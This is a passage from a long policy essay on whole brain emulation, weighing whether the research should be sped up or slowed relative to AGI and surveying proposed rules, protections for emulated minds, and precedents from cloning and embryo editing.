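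British law requires anyone who experiments on a living vertebrate to have a licence from the Home Office. Under Home Office guidance, a national committee of experts considers the most sensitive cases, including experiments that might make a large animal's brain work more like a human one. Japan also regulates embryos that mix human and animal cells, but in 2019 it began to let approved researchers bring them to term. A scientist who is refused permission in one country may therefore get it in another.

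Companies that rent out neurons on chips face fewer rules than any of these laboratories. If they buy an established human cell line without the donor's name, American research rules don't usually treat the work as involving a human subject. Animal-protection laws don't apply either, because a dish of cells isn't an animal. European law on animal experiments covers live animals, so a scientist could also hurt a perfect emulation of a mouse without seeking approval.

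## Should emulation research be sped up, slowed down or left alone?

There is little reason to rush towards a human emulation while AGI looks likely to come first, because AI developers could use whatever emulation researchers learned about the brain along the way. The case for rushing would be much stronger if governments stopped AI development for decades, giving researchers time to finish an emulation. There is a better case today for mapping the brain circuits behind human drives, though nobody has shown that such a map would make AI safer.

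### The case for speed

Many people who want emulation sooner want it as protection against AI. The Foresight Institute's report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulations as software minds that would share human values because they came from human brains. AGI forecasts had recently moved earlier, and the institute asked thirty researchers whether a concerted effort could finish emulation in time to help. Michael Andregg spoke at the workshop about the computing power a human emulation would need, and his company, Eon Systems, now aims to build one.

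A copied person would already have values such as fairness, which engineers who build AI from scratch have to find a way to put into the machine. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies in the same way they screen people. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, because human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment.

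Progress in emulation should also be easier to follow than progress in AI. Researchers will almost certainly emulate a worm before a human, which gives everyone else some warning. They can also check their work at each stage, since it is easy to tell whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse.

The third hope is that emulated people could keep up with AI, supervise it and work on making it safe. Eth relied on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people. If they were only about five times faster, as a more recent estimate suggests, twenty emulated researchers would do the work of a hundred people.

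Foresight Institute set three conditions for the strategy: AGI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and rushing must not create other dangers. Evidence for the second condition is thin. Robert McIntyre of Nectome told the workshop that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, and that uploading might be possible within five years. More than three years later, nobody has mapped a mouse brain, and the lowest estimate for imaging a human brain in a year is $4 billion. The workshop's own grants were only $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and went to the project proposals that participants voted best.

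*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also disputes the argument from values, on the grounds that language models have already absorbed a detailed picture of what people care about and that researchers can interview people, which doesn't kill them as destructive brain scanning would. But supporters of emulation want a mind that shares people's values, and an AI can know those values without sharing them.

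### Is earlier safer?

Another of Eckersley and Sandberg's reasons to hurry is that computers keep getting cheaper. If emulation arrives while computing is expensive, only a few emulations can run at first and society has time to adjust. If it arrives later, huge numbers could start work almost at once.

Sandberg measures this by the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when the technology first works. He thinks emulations start to compete with human workers when that number reaches roughly one. A supercomputer able to hold one emulation costs around $600 million today. The table assumes, for illustration, that this price halves every two years.

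| When emulation arrives | Computer for one emulation | Emulations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $600 million | 0.002 |
| 2048 | $290,000 | 3 |
| 2064 | $1,100 | about 900 |

On these figures, the change would be far more gradual if emulations arrived in 2048 instead of 2064. But the argument assumes that emulations will be the technology that transforms the economy. If AGI has already done so, a few hundred extra emulations per $1 million would matter much less.

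Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Laboratories could then collect scans that nobody can run yet, and emulations of many different people would start at the same time once somebody worked out how to run them. In Sandberg's model, by contrast, if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may become the templates for many copies, which would concentrate power in a few personalities.

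These two pieces of advice conflict. If scans are stored until neuroscience catches up, computers keep improving in the meantime, so emulation starts more suddenly. Sandberg warns that when neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough can come long after the public has stopped paying attention. In the more extreme runs of his model, $1 million then pays for billions of emulations, though he is unsure how seriously to take those runs. Building up scans is therefore clearly safer only if the neuroscience follows soon afterwards. It would also create a collection of unprotected minds that somebody could steal.

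### Three routes and a second transition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two objections to speeding up emulation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first is that the research may produce brain-derived AI instead, which he considers the most dangerous kind. Eth accepts this ranking and compares the three routes:

| Route | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Cleaner design, so easier to give it chosen goals | Human values are hard to specify, and it could improve itself very quickly |
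| Brain-derived AI | Shares some features with people | As messy as a brain, without the compassion |
| Emulation | Inherits human values and tolerates small errors | Messy, and stronger AI could still follow |

Eth draws the result as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as an AI's design gets closer to a brain, because the design gets messier, then rises steeply as the AI becomes a nearly complete copy and picks up human values. The curve reflects Eth's judgement rather than data, but it explains the worry well, since researchers working towards a nearly complete copy have to pass through the dangerous designs in between. Eth also places a generic emulation between brain-derived AI and a copy of a particular person. The first human emulations will probably be generic, so they may not be as safe as the top of the curve suggests.

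Bostrom's second objection is that emulation wouldn't remove the need to deal with stronger AI later. AI built from scratch isn't limited by the brain's architecture, so somebody would eventually build it even if emulation came first. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Whether two transitions are worse depends on how much the emulations would help with the later one. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from introducing emulations, b the risk from building stronger AI once they exist, and c the risk from building it without them. Emulation first is safer if

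a + b − ab < c.

Suppose c is 30%. If emulations carry a 5% risk of their own, they only have to bring the later risk down to about 26%. If they carry a 20% risk, they have to bring it below 12.5%.

Eth thinks a is small because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post is less confident because an emulation that had improved its own mind would have far more power than anyone else, and very unequal societies rarely treat the weak well. Eth also expects emulated researchers to be careful, clever and fast enough to make b much smaller than c. If they ran at only five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour, they would help less. Eth acknowledges that fierce competition in an emulation economy could push firms to skip safeguards.

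Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-derived AI more likely to come first. The paper recommends developing tiny probes that could record inside living neurons, because emulation probably needs them and brain-derived AI may not. It also recommends promoting such safeguards rather than trying to slow the risky research, since a campaign for restraint might persuade only the careful researchers to stop. But a careless or merely ambitious developer wouldn't have to wait for an emulation project to fail, and Flourish is already looking for the brain's algorithms.

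### The danger of a half-finished emulation

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post develops Bostrom's first objection into a case against the whole field. He doesn't oppose human emulations themselves. He thinks an emulated person who could safely increase their own intelligence might save humanity from AI. His objection is to the route:

1. A human emulation needs many components, including electrical signalling, learning rules, slow changes in gene activity and the particular circuits of each region.
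2. Some components are much harder to get than others. They may be deep in the brain, rare, very small or slow to change, so researchers will solve the easy ones years before the hard ones.
3. They will therefore have partial brain emulations long before they have a whole one. He uses the term broadly, so that an accurate long-term model of a single neuron counts, as do the tools for making one.
4. AI developers can take these parts, enlarge them and train them. They don't need the result to be human, only useful.
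5. The research is therefore harmful until it almost completely succeeds. He puts the harmful range at anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems solved.

Most projects that make progress would stop somewhere inside that range. Machine learning makes this more likely, because it is easier to train a model to perform well than to train it to work as a human brain does. Each time researchers use training to fill a gap in the data, the system becomes more capable without becoming much more human. He imagines an emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else, because its learning rules came from training rather than from a brain.

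Leaving out the learning rules would avoid copying the most dangerous part, but he thinks the result would be nearly useless, because an emulated person who lasts one minute can do about what a language model already does.

Another suggestion is to emulate only animals until the methods are reliable. One commenter argued that a mouse emulation could never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that somebody else could copy the mouse's cortex many times and train the larger version. The same commenter pointed out that engineers can read every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks, so a working brain model might not reveal its algorithm either. That is a good reply to the fear that researchers will learn too much, but a weaker one to the fear that somebody will enlarge the model, because enlarging it doesn't require understanding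 it.

The historical evidence is against him. The 2026 memo lists the main advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It finds none on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Benson-Tilsen accepts that little has crossed over and says this is because brain science hasn't yet produced much worth taking. He could be right, but that explanation makes his claim hard to test until somebody has a good partial emulation. The fly-wired networks described earlier are weak evidence that the danger isn't close, because they gained little or nothing that engineers couldn't get in other ways.

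He also says he would be wrong if AI developers found partial emulations harder to use than he expects, or if research that only maps wiring did more good than harm.

### Mapping the drives

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has argued for the last exception since 2023. He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain most of what he calls innate drives, which make people dislike pain, like food and, he believes, care about others.

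If scientists work out the brain's learning algorithms first, developers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes wants scientists to work out the drives first, and thinks neuroscience is proceeding in the wrong order because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study learning.

Byrnes thinks a connectome would add little to what scientists already know about learning in the cortex but would help much more with the drives. These depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. A connectome would show which ones to study first.

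Byrnes adds that a developer doesn't need to know how human drives work to build AGI, so commercial research won't necessarily find out. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, makes a similar case. Existing brain maps leave out the deep regions most involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI companies train their models on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may change a model's behaviour without changing its goals. Payne's nonprofit, E11 Bio, could benefit if funders agreed. Byrnes says that a White House document on research priorities has cited the essay.

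The weak point in this argument is the step from a brain map to a safer AI. A connectome doesn't show which cells produce compassion, so researchers would also need theories, follow-up experiments and probably molecular data. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ even from a chimpanzee's, which would limit what researchers can learn from animals. In 2023 he thought it reasonable to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s, but he now talks about 2040, 2050 or later. Many forecasts put AGI before that. Benson-Tilsen doubts the approach for a more basic reason: he thinks research that avoids the core of intelligence probably can't explain how a mind keeps its values as it becomes smarter.

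Still, the two agree on more than their titles suggest. Byrnes accepts Benson-Tilsen's main point, that an organisation trying to build true human emulations would create dangerous capabilities on the way. Both want the cortex's learning algorithm to stay unknown for longer. Benson-Tilsen says his argument isn't mainly about projects that only map wiring, and he gives some credence to the idea that they could help. A map of just the hypothalamus and brainstem might suit both of them better than a map of the whole brain. It would miss some of those regions' connections to the rest of the brain, but it would be smaller and cheaper, and AI developers would learn almost nothing about the cortex from it.

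### Would more money make any difference?

The memo concludes that both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated. It assumes that AGI comes first and that governments then pause further AI development, using the AI they already have to build emulations. Money spent today would matter only if it made emulations arrive just before the pause collapsed instead of just after.

Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts t months is then e^(−ht). Emulations take T months to build, and earlier spending makes them arrive Δ months sooner. This helps only if the pause collapses during those Δ months, which has a probability of

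e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ Δ·h·e^(−hT).

The result is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the pause lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build. It then equals Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months and that building emulations would take 12 months, so the spending could gain at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%.

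| Average length of the pause | Chance that the money makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

A short pause usually ends before emulations are ready, with or without the extra $100 million, and a long one usually gives them time to arrive anyway. Since nobody can choose the ideal length, the memo puts the chance that the money gets emulations ready in time, when they otherwise wouldn't be, at 0.3%. It multiplies this by a 1% chance that such a pause happens and emulations turn out to be useful, then by a guess that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. By this estimate, the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

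If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by three in a million would save 24,000 lives on average, at a cost of about $4,000 each, so the reduction is less trivial than it looks. The memo argues against an investment of this size on the grounds that other ways of reducing AI risk are likely to achieve more for the money. It estimates that $10 million might be worth spending, because the first dollars spent achieve the most.

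Nearly every input is a guess. The 0.3 months, for example, comes from assuming that if AGI is ten years away, all the field's work before then will save two months afterwards, and that an extra $100 million would be about 15% of the field's total spending. The estimate of 12 months to build emulations is better supported, because neurons take months to mature, but it could easily be off by half. There is almost no evidence for the 1% or the ten percentage points.

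The harm from bringing AGI forward could also change the answer. The memo assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. The memo calls this negligible, but the benefit is only three in a million. If delaying AGI by a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days does more harm than the emulations do good. Many people who worry about AI think a year's delay would reduce the risk by far more than that.

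Benson-Tilsen would say that even 0.8 days is too low, because it treats emulation research like average neuroscience, when emulation research aims to copy the parts of the brain that matter. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of revealing something that brought AGI forward by five years, it would bring AGI forward by 18 days on average.

A pause that began *before* AGI would overturn the result in the other direction. Without AGI to help, building an emulation might take 20 years. $100 million is several times the field's current annual funding, so it might shorten that by two years. In months, the same formula then gives up to 24 ÷ (2.718 × 240), or nearly 4%. If the chance of a useful pause were also 10% instead of 1%, the benefit would be more than 100 times the memo's figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but the benefit depends heavily on when a pause starts.

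The model also leaves out ordinary reasons to study the brain. Jeffrey Brown, the MIT doctoral student, told the McGovern Institute that careful emulation work could be tremendously valuable for neuroscience. He worries that careless work could lead people to entrust their health or their decisions to a digital model that isn't really them.

### Where the three camps disagree

| Question | Speed it up | Slow it down | Leave it alone |
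|---|---|---|---|
| Could emulation arrive before AGI? | Yes, with enough money or a pause | Only with a very long pause | Almost certainly not |
| Could AI developers use partial emulations? | Perhaps, but the risk is worth taking | Yes, and they would get there first | Brain research has barely helped them so far |
| Would emulated people be safer than AI? | Yes | Yes, if the copy is nearly complete | Probably not by enough to matter |
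| What should funders do? | Pay for a concerted effort | Avoid projects that aim at human emulation | Spend most of the money elsewhere |

Byrnes doesn't fit into any one column, because he would speed up mapping and slow down research on the cortex's learning algorithm.

A long pause in AI would sharpen the disagreement between the first two camps. It would give researchers time to finish developing emulation, so some supporters want to fund that work as soon as AI research stops. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would undermine the pause. Governments can limit large data centres, but a new learning algorithm taken from a brain might need little computing, and governments would be paying scientists to find it.

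Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it can be delayed. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. As an illustration, he says he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe within ten years. Byrnes puts the chance of AGI taking more than 20 years at somewhat under half and doubts that anybody can stop basic research around the world. If Byrnes is right, refusing to map the brain's drives would delay AGI very little, and developers might have to design an AI's drives without knowing how human ones work.

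## What rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Nobody has written a complete set of rules for brain emulation. The proposals range from advice for researchers to a worldwide ban, and most would restrain only a start-up that cares about its reputation. A secretive state could ignore nearly all of them. An AI company pursuing emulation after AGI would be easier to regulate, if inspectors could enter its data centres and legislators had passed the rules before it began.

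Very few people work on the subject. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left ethical and social questions out of their survey. In an undated profile, 80,000 Hours wrote that it knew of nobody working full time on whether to pursue emulation. That still seems roughly right, because although Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes and the 2026 memo examine the question in detail, it doesn't appear to be anyone's full-time work. Research on digital minds in general is growing, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a 2026 roundup, and some of it would also apply to emulations.

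### What inspectors could see

A rule is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a developer breaks it. The table shows what inspectors could monitor in three cases.

| | Start-up before AGI | Secretive state | AI company after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | Orders and rented laboratory time | Imported cameras and lasers, unless it makes its own | Little, if its robots build them |
| People | Hiring from a tiny field | Researchers who stop publishing | Very few to watch |
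| Donor | Consent forms and brain-bank records | Nothing, unless somebody talks | The contract with the donor |
| Animal tests | Ethics committee records | Hundreds of microscopes, if it tests on monkeys | A few months of work on mice |
| Chips | The cloud company's records | Satellite images of the building, but not what it calculates | The company's own logs, if the law gives access |

### Advice for researchers

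In his 2014 paper, Sandberg proposed treating an emulated animal like the real one. He also wanted strict privacy for emulated people, and either legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Researchers and their ethics committees could adopt the animal rule themselves, but protecting emulated people in these ways would need legislation.

The rule for animals has a drawback. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg told an audience that emulations can't replace laboratory animals until the emulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably take experiments on laboratory animals. Owning the hardware would be expensive, and even a trustee who leased the computers on the emulation's behalf would have to pay $350 million a year.

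Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework*, still a draft open to public comment, covers personal identity, moral status, fair access and safety. The foundation began it partly because AI developers had often thought about ethics only after releasing their products, according to its newsletter, Carboncopies (2025). Anyone can also send concerns to the foundation's ethics team through a form on Carboncopies' *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*. The team promises to review each one, but it has no power to inspect laboratories or punish anyone.

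Advice like this can still influence a start-up, which needs investors, university partners and journals that will publish its work. Nectome, for example, lost its partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because of bad publicity. A secret state programme has no such partners, and an AI company with its own money, computers and robots might not need any.

### A ban until 2050

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His argument has three steps:

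1. Nobody should risk greatly increasing the amount of suffering in the world without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could multiply until they outnumbered people, and the resulting suffering might be impossible to undo.
3. Without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate how large this risk is, and it is wrong to run an incalculable risk of this size.

Metzinger wants governments to fund research on suffering during the ban, and to end the ban early or extend it depending on what researchers find. He admits that this research might lead to the first machine that suffers. He also expects commercial pressure to build systems that can suffer, because they might learn faster.

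He lists four conditions that any being must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a model of itself as the one who suffers. Engineers who design an AI from scratch could try to keep it from meeting one of them, but emulation developers could not, because a faithful copy of a human brain would reproduce whatever allows the original to suffer. If governments relaxed the ban for AI systems that failed at least one of the conditions, they would have good reason to keep it for emulations.

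On Schons's optimistic dates, the ban would come in time to stop mouse emulations, but a human emulation might become possible just as the ban expired in 2050. It also wouldn't clearly cover scanning, because a stored scan feels nothing, so laboratories could collect scans for decades and start running them all once the ban ended.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposal rests on a category error and is unsound as he states it. That objection has less force against a ban on emulations than it may have for AI in general, because emulations would copy the only kind of organ we know can suffer.

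Enforcement is a larger problem. Metzinger presented his ideas at the European Parliament in 2017, but the EU can't enforce a global ban. A pause in AI development has had far more attention, yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still leaves open which legal tools would work for one, which agencies would use them, and how much would need international agreement.

A pause in AI would not necessarily stop emulation either. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, the government restricts research on models that beat a certain AI system on benchmarks. OpenMind's emulations score lower than that system, so the company can legally build Emma.

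A ban would probably stop a start-up, because few investors would pay for illegal research. A state could sign the treaty and carry on in secret, and inspectors would have the best chance of catching it during the scan. Because of the word "knowingly", an AI company's lawyers could defend it by saying that its managers sincerely believed software can't feel anything, a belief that several respectable theories of consciousness would support.

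### Permission before each step

Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a milder proposal in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*. He noticed that many rules covered biologists who might accidentally make a laboratory animal cleverer, but none covered engineers who might build a human-like mind. He suggests that companies assess the consequences before they take critical steps, much as reviewers assess a drug trial before it begins. An agency such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission could check that they had done so.

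Moreno worries that once a machine surpasses people, a recall may come too late. An early emulation would be easier to recall, since it would fill a large data centre and its owner could switch it off. But switching it off might kill somebody, so review before the first run matters even more than it does for a drug.

Moreno was writing about human-like AI in general and doesn't say which steps are critical. For emulation, the order of the research suggests some. Nobody seems to have published a full scheme of this kind, but one might look like this:

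| Milestone | What the developer would have to do next |
|---|---|
| A fly or fish emulation passes agreed tests | Register the project and publish the results |
| A mouse emulation passes | Submit experiments on it to an animal ethics committee, and report large orders for microscopes |
| A monkey emulation passes | Let inspectors into the laboratory and the data centre |
| A human donor volunteers | Get a licence for the scan, and set aside money for the emulation's care |
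| The human scan is finished | Get a second licence before running it |

The second licence matters because a scan is much easier to detect than a running emulation. Ten years of running costs come to $3.5 billion at current estimates, so the requirement to fund care would alone rule out most start-ups.

Someone would also have to decide when an emulation had passed. After Eon's fly video, Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and measures of success. The Carboncopies foundation is building artificial brains whose workings it knows completely, so that researchers can check whether their methods recover those workings. This would test the methods but not a finished emulation. The foundation also exists to promote emulation, so it shouldn't be the only examiner.

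Rules tied to milestones suit a start-up well because it wants to announce its successes anyway. A state could emulate a mouse in secret, and inspectors might see no sign of the work until it moved on to monkeys or a human.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an AI company after AGI would need two to four months for testing on mice and another two to four to scan a human. Few legislatures could write and pass a law in that time, so the rules for human emulation would have to be in force before the mouse emulation worked. They would also have to require the developer to get permission before scanning a human. If the developer only had to notify an agency, the scan might be over before officials could act.

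### Protections for the emulation

The most detailed proposals concern what people would owe to a digital mind once it existed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, offer theirs tentatively, and say they aren't ready to endorse them with confidence. Several would apply directly to emulations:

- **Work.** Nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it.
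- **Copying.** Copying a mind against its will is an abuse, and governments should regulate how many new minds anyone may create.
- **Editing.** An earlier saved version of a mind could examine proposed changes to its character and veto them.
- **Storage.** Developers should keep the saved states of early AI systems, so that society can later compensate them for restrictions it imposed for safety.
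- **Inspection.** Governments should be able to check what happens inside private computers, perhaps through something like a child protection service.

Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could agree to everything and be copied into an enormous exploited workforce. They add that developers should create minds likely to be glad to exist, and avoid creating miserable ones even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

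The costs of these protections vary widely. The disks to store an emulation cost about as much as running it for one hour, so a company would have no good financial reason to delete anyone. Somebody would have to look after the disks for decades, though, and an independent trustee with its own funds would be safer than the developer. In the 1970s a cryonics group in California ran out of money and let the bodies in its vault thaw. Limits on copying are less urgent while the hardware already restricts it.

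Inspectors could look for early emulations without mass surveillance, because no laptop or office server could hold one. They could inspect only large data centres. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that forgets what it has seen, like those in Shulman's treaty teams. If its code were public, the company being inspected could check that it would not leak trade secrets. An AI could do this job at far lower cost than an emulated person.

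Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that officials could effectively protect emulations by licensing their creators, monitoring how they are treated, and punishing abuse. The officials would have their own interests and limited knowledge, like anyone else, and companies might influence who gets a licence. He cites studies in which investigations by child protection services had no measurable effect on children's wellbeing, and points out that researchers lack agreed criteria for judging whether ethics boards protect anyone. America's Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats bred for research, so if Congress simply extended it to emulated animals, it would probably not cover the first emulated mammal.

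Chomanski proposes competition instead. Emulated people would earn money and pay private agencies to protect them, and would switch if their agency did a bad job. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so outsiders could sue abusive owners on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Chomanski admits that this would give those outsiders a reason to hope for abuse.

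Chomanski's scheme doesn't work at current prices, because an early emulation would cost far more to run than it could earn, so it couldn't pay a protection agency. To move to another country, it would need a large data centre there. Its owner would also have to let it go, and if the owner refused, only a court or a police force could compel them. The scheme therefore relies on the same imperfect officials that Chomanski wants to avoid. His idea of letting outsiders sue is more practical, because it requires nothing from the emulation.

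A start-up would probably accept most of these protections, especially if its first customers planned to be emulated themselves. An AI company could afford them, and its own logs would record whether it had complied. A state that wanted loyal copies of one official would have strong reasons to refuse them, and the copies would have little recourse because the state would control both the courts and the computers.

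### A CERN for emulation

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, in 1954. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. People have often suggested a similar laboratory for AI, and supporters of the Human Brain Project called it a "CERN for the brain". No one seems to have worked out a detailed version for human emulation. The appeal is that if governments built the first emulation together, no single one would own it.

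The members could enforce this partly with cryptography, by encrypting the scan and splitting the key into pieces so that, for example, any five of eight holders must cooperate to use it. No government could then run the scan alone. But the computers would have to be in some country, and its army could seize them while the emulation was running, when the data would be unencrypted.

CERN also had an easier task, because nobody expected to make a fortune or win a war with its discoveries, so members had little reason to cheat. The primate-mapping consortium in Shanghai is a closer comparison, and American institutions have stayed out of it because of tensions between the US and China. A state with a secret programme could join a shared laboratory, learn from its publications and continue its own work at home.

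Start-ups would probably benefit from a joint project as suppliers, but an AI company might finish first. CERN's convention took effect almost five years after the first formal proposal, whereas a company with AGI might need little more than a year to produce an emulation. A joint project would therefore have to exist before AGI, when few governments would see any reason to pay for it.

### Cloning and edited babies

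*Can software suffer?*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of Sandberg's paper, compares emulation researchers with earlier scientists who worked on stem cells and cloning. Cloning is the more encouraging precedent. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and almost 30 years later there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have done so but never produced proof.

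International law only partly explains the restraint on human reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries banned it, but the United States has no federal ban. Negotiations on a UN treaty failed because governments couldn't agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

The ban also held because cloning was dangerous and hardly anyone wanted it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When scientists at Mu-ming Poo's institute in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy babies. A doctor who tried to clone humans would have needed many women to risk miscarriage or the death of an infant, and most infertile couples had better options.

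The rules against editing the genes of future children did not prevent it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such editing before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from his experiment was born later.

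He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and inexpensive laboratory tools to create gene-edited babies. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this but carried no clear criminal penalty. A court later found that he had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists had known about his plans and had not alerted the authorities. A journalist found the clinical trial in a public register only after the twins had been born.

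The court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A Russian scientist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not carry them out, so punishment and disapproval may have discouraged imitators. But commercial interest has returned. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to research embryo editing.

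Before AGI, scanning a human brain resembles cloning, because it is difficult, expensive and hard to do alone. Running a finished scan is more like editing an embryo, since a small group with the right equipment could do it quietly, which is another reason for inspectors to concentrate on the scan. But the comparison with cloning is too optimistic in one respect. A ruler or billionaire who wants to live forever gains nothing from a clone, which is a baby with none of the original's memories, but might get exactly what they want from a personal emulation.

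### Is it too early for rules?

Many researchers would say it is too early to write rules. Nobody has emulated even a worm faithfully, and no one knows which level of detail, hardware or kind of organisation will succeed. Rules written now might burden a tiny field, miss the real danger and be hard to change. The Ohio bill that would declare all AI systems nonsentient, for example, has no expiry date, and it would settle in law a question that scientists can't yet answer.

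In a comment on Schons's essay at Asimov Press, a reader asked whether a faithful human emulation would deserve the same protection as a person. Someone, apparently Schons, replied that emulation research has to deal with such questions once it is sophisticated enough. Waiting until then is reasonable for questions such as whether an emulation may vote.

But some decisions need to be made early. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, Sandberg urged researchers to consider ethics and security early in development. Researchers who get used to calling their models "just simulations" will have reason to keep doing so, since calling them anything more would mean more paperwork and awkward questions about past experiments. Ownership is also hard to undo. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks without asking her. Laboratories worldwide came to depend on those cells,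 and her family did not reach its first settlement with a company that profited from them until 2023.

Organoid researchers are already planning oversight of their field. Participants at the Asilomar Conference found that university boards review one experiment at a time, professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, and no international body watches the whole field. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) describes plans for a permanent guidance system that would advise local committees and study public opinion, although the participants didn't agree on who should run it. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) followed in May with its own recommendations. A similar body for emulation could not stop a state from working in secret, but it could be small and cheap, and it could change its advice as the evidence changed.

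A first step might be to add a question about emulation to the forms that brain donors sign. Brain banks are storing tissue that somebody may be able to scan in 30 years, and most donors have probably never considered whether they would want to be emulated. Donors can only be asked while they are alive, and adding the question would cost almost nothing.
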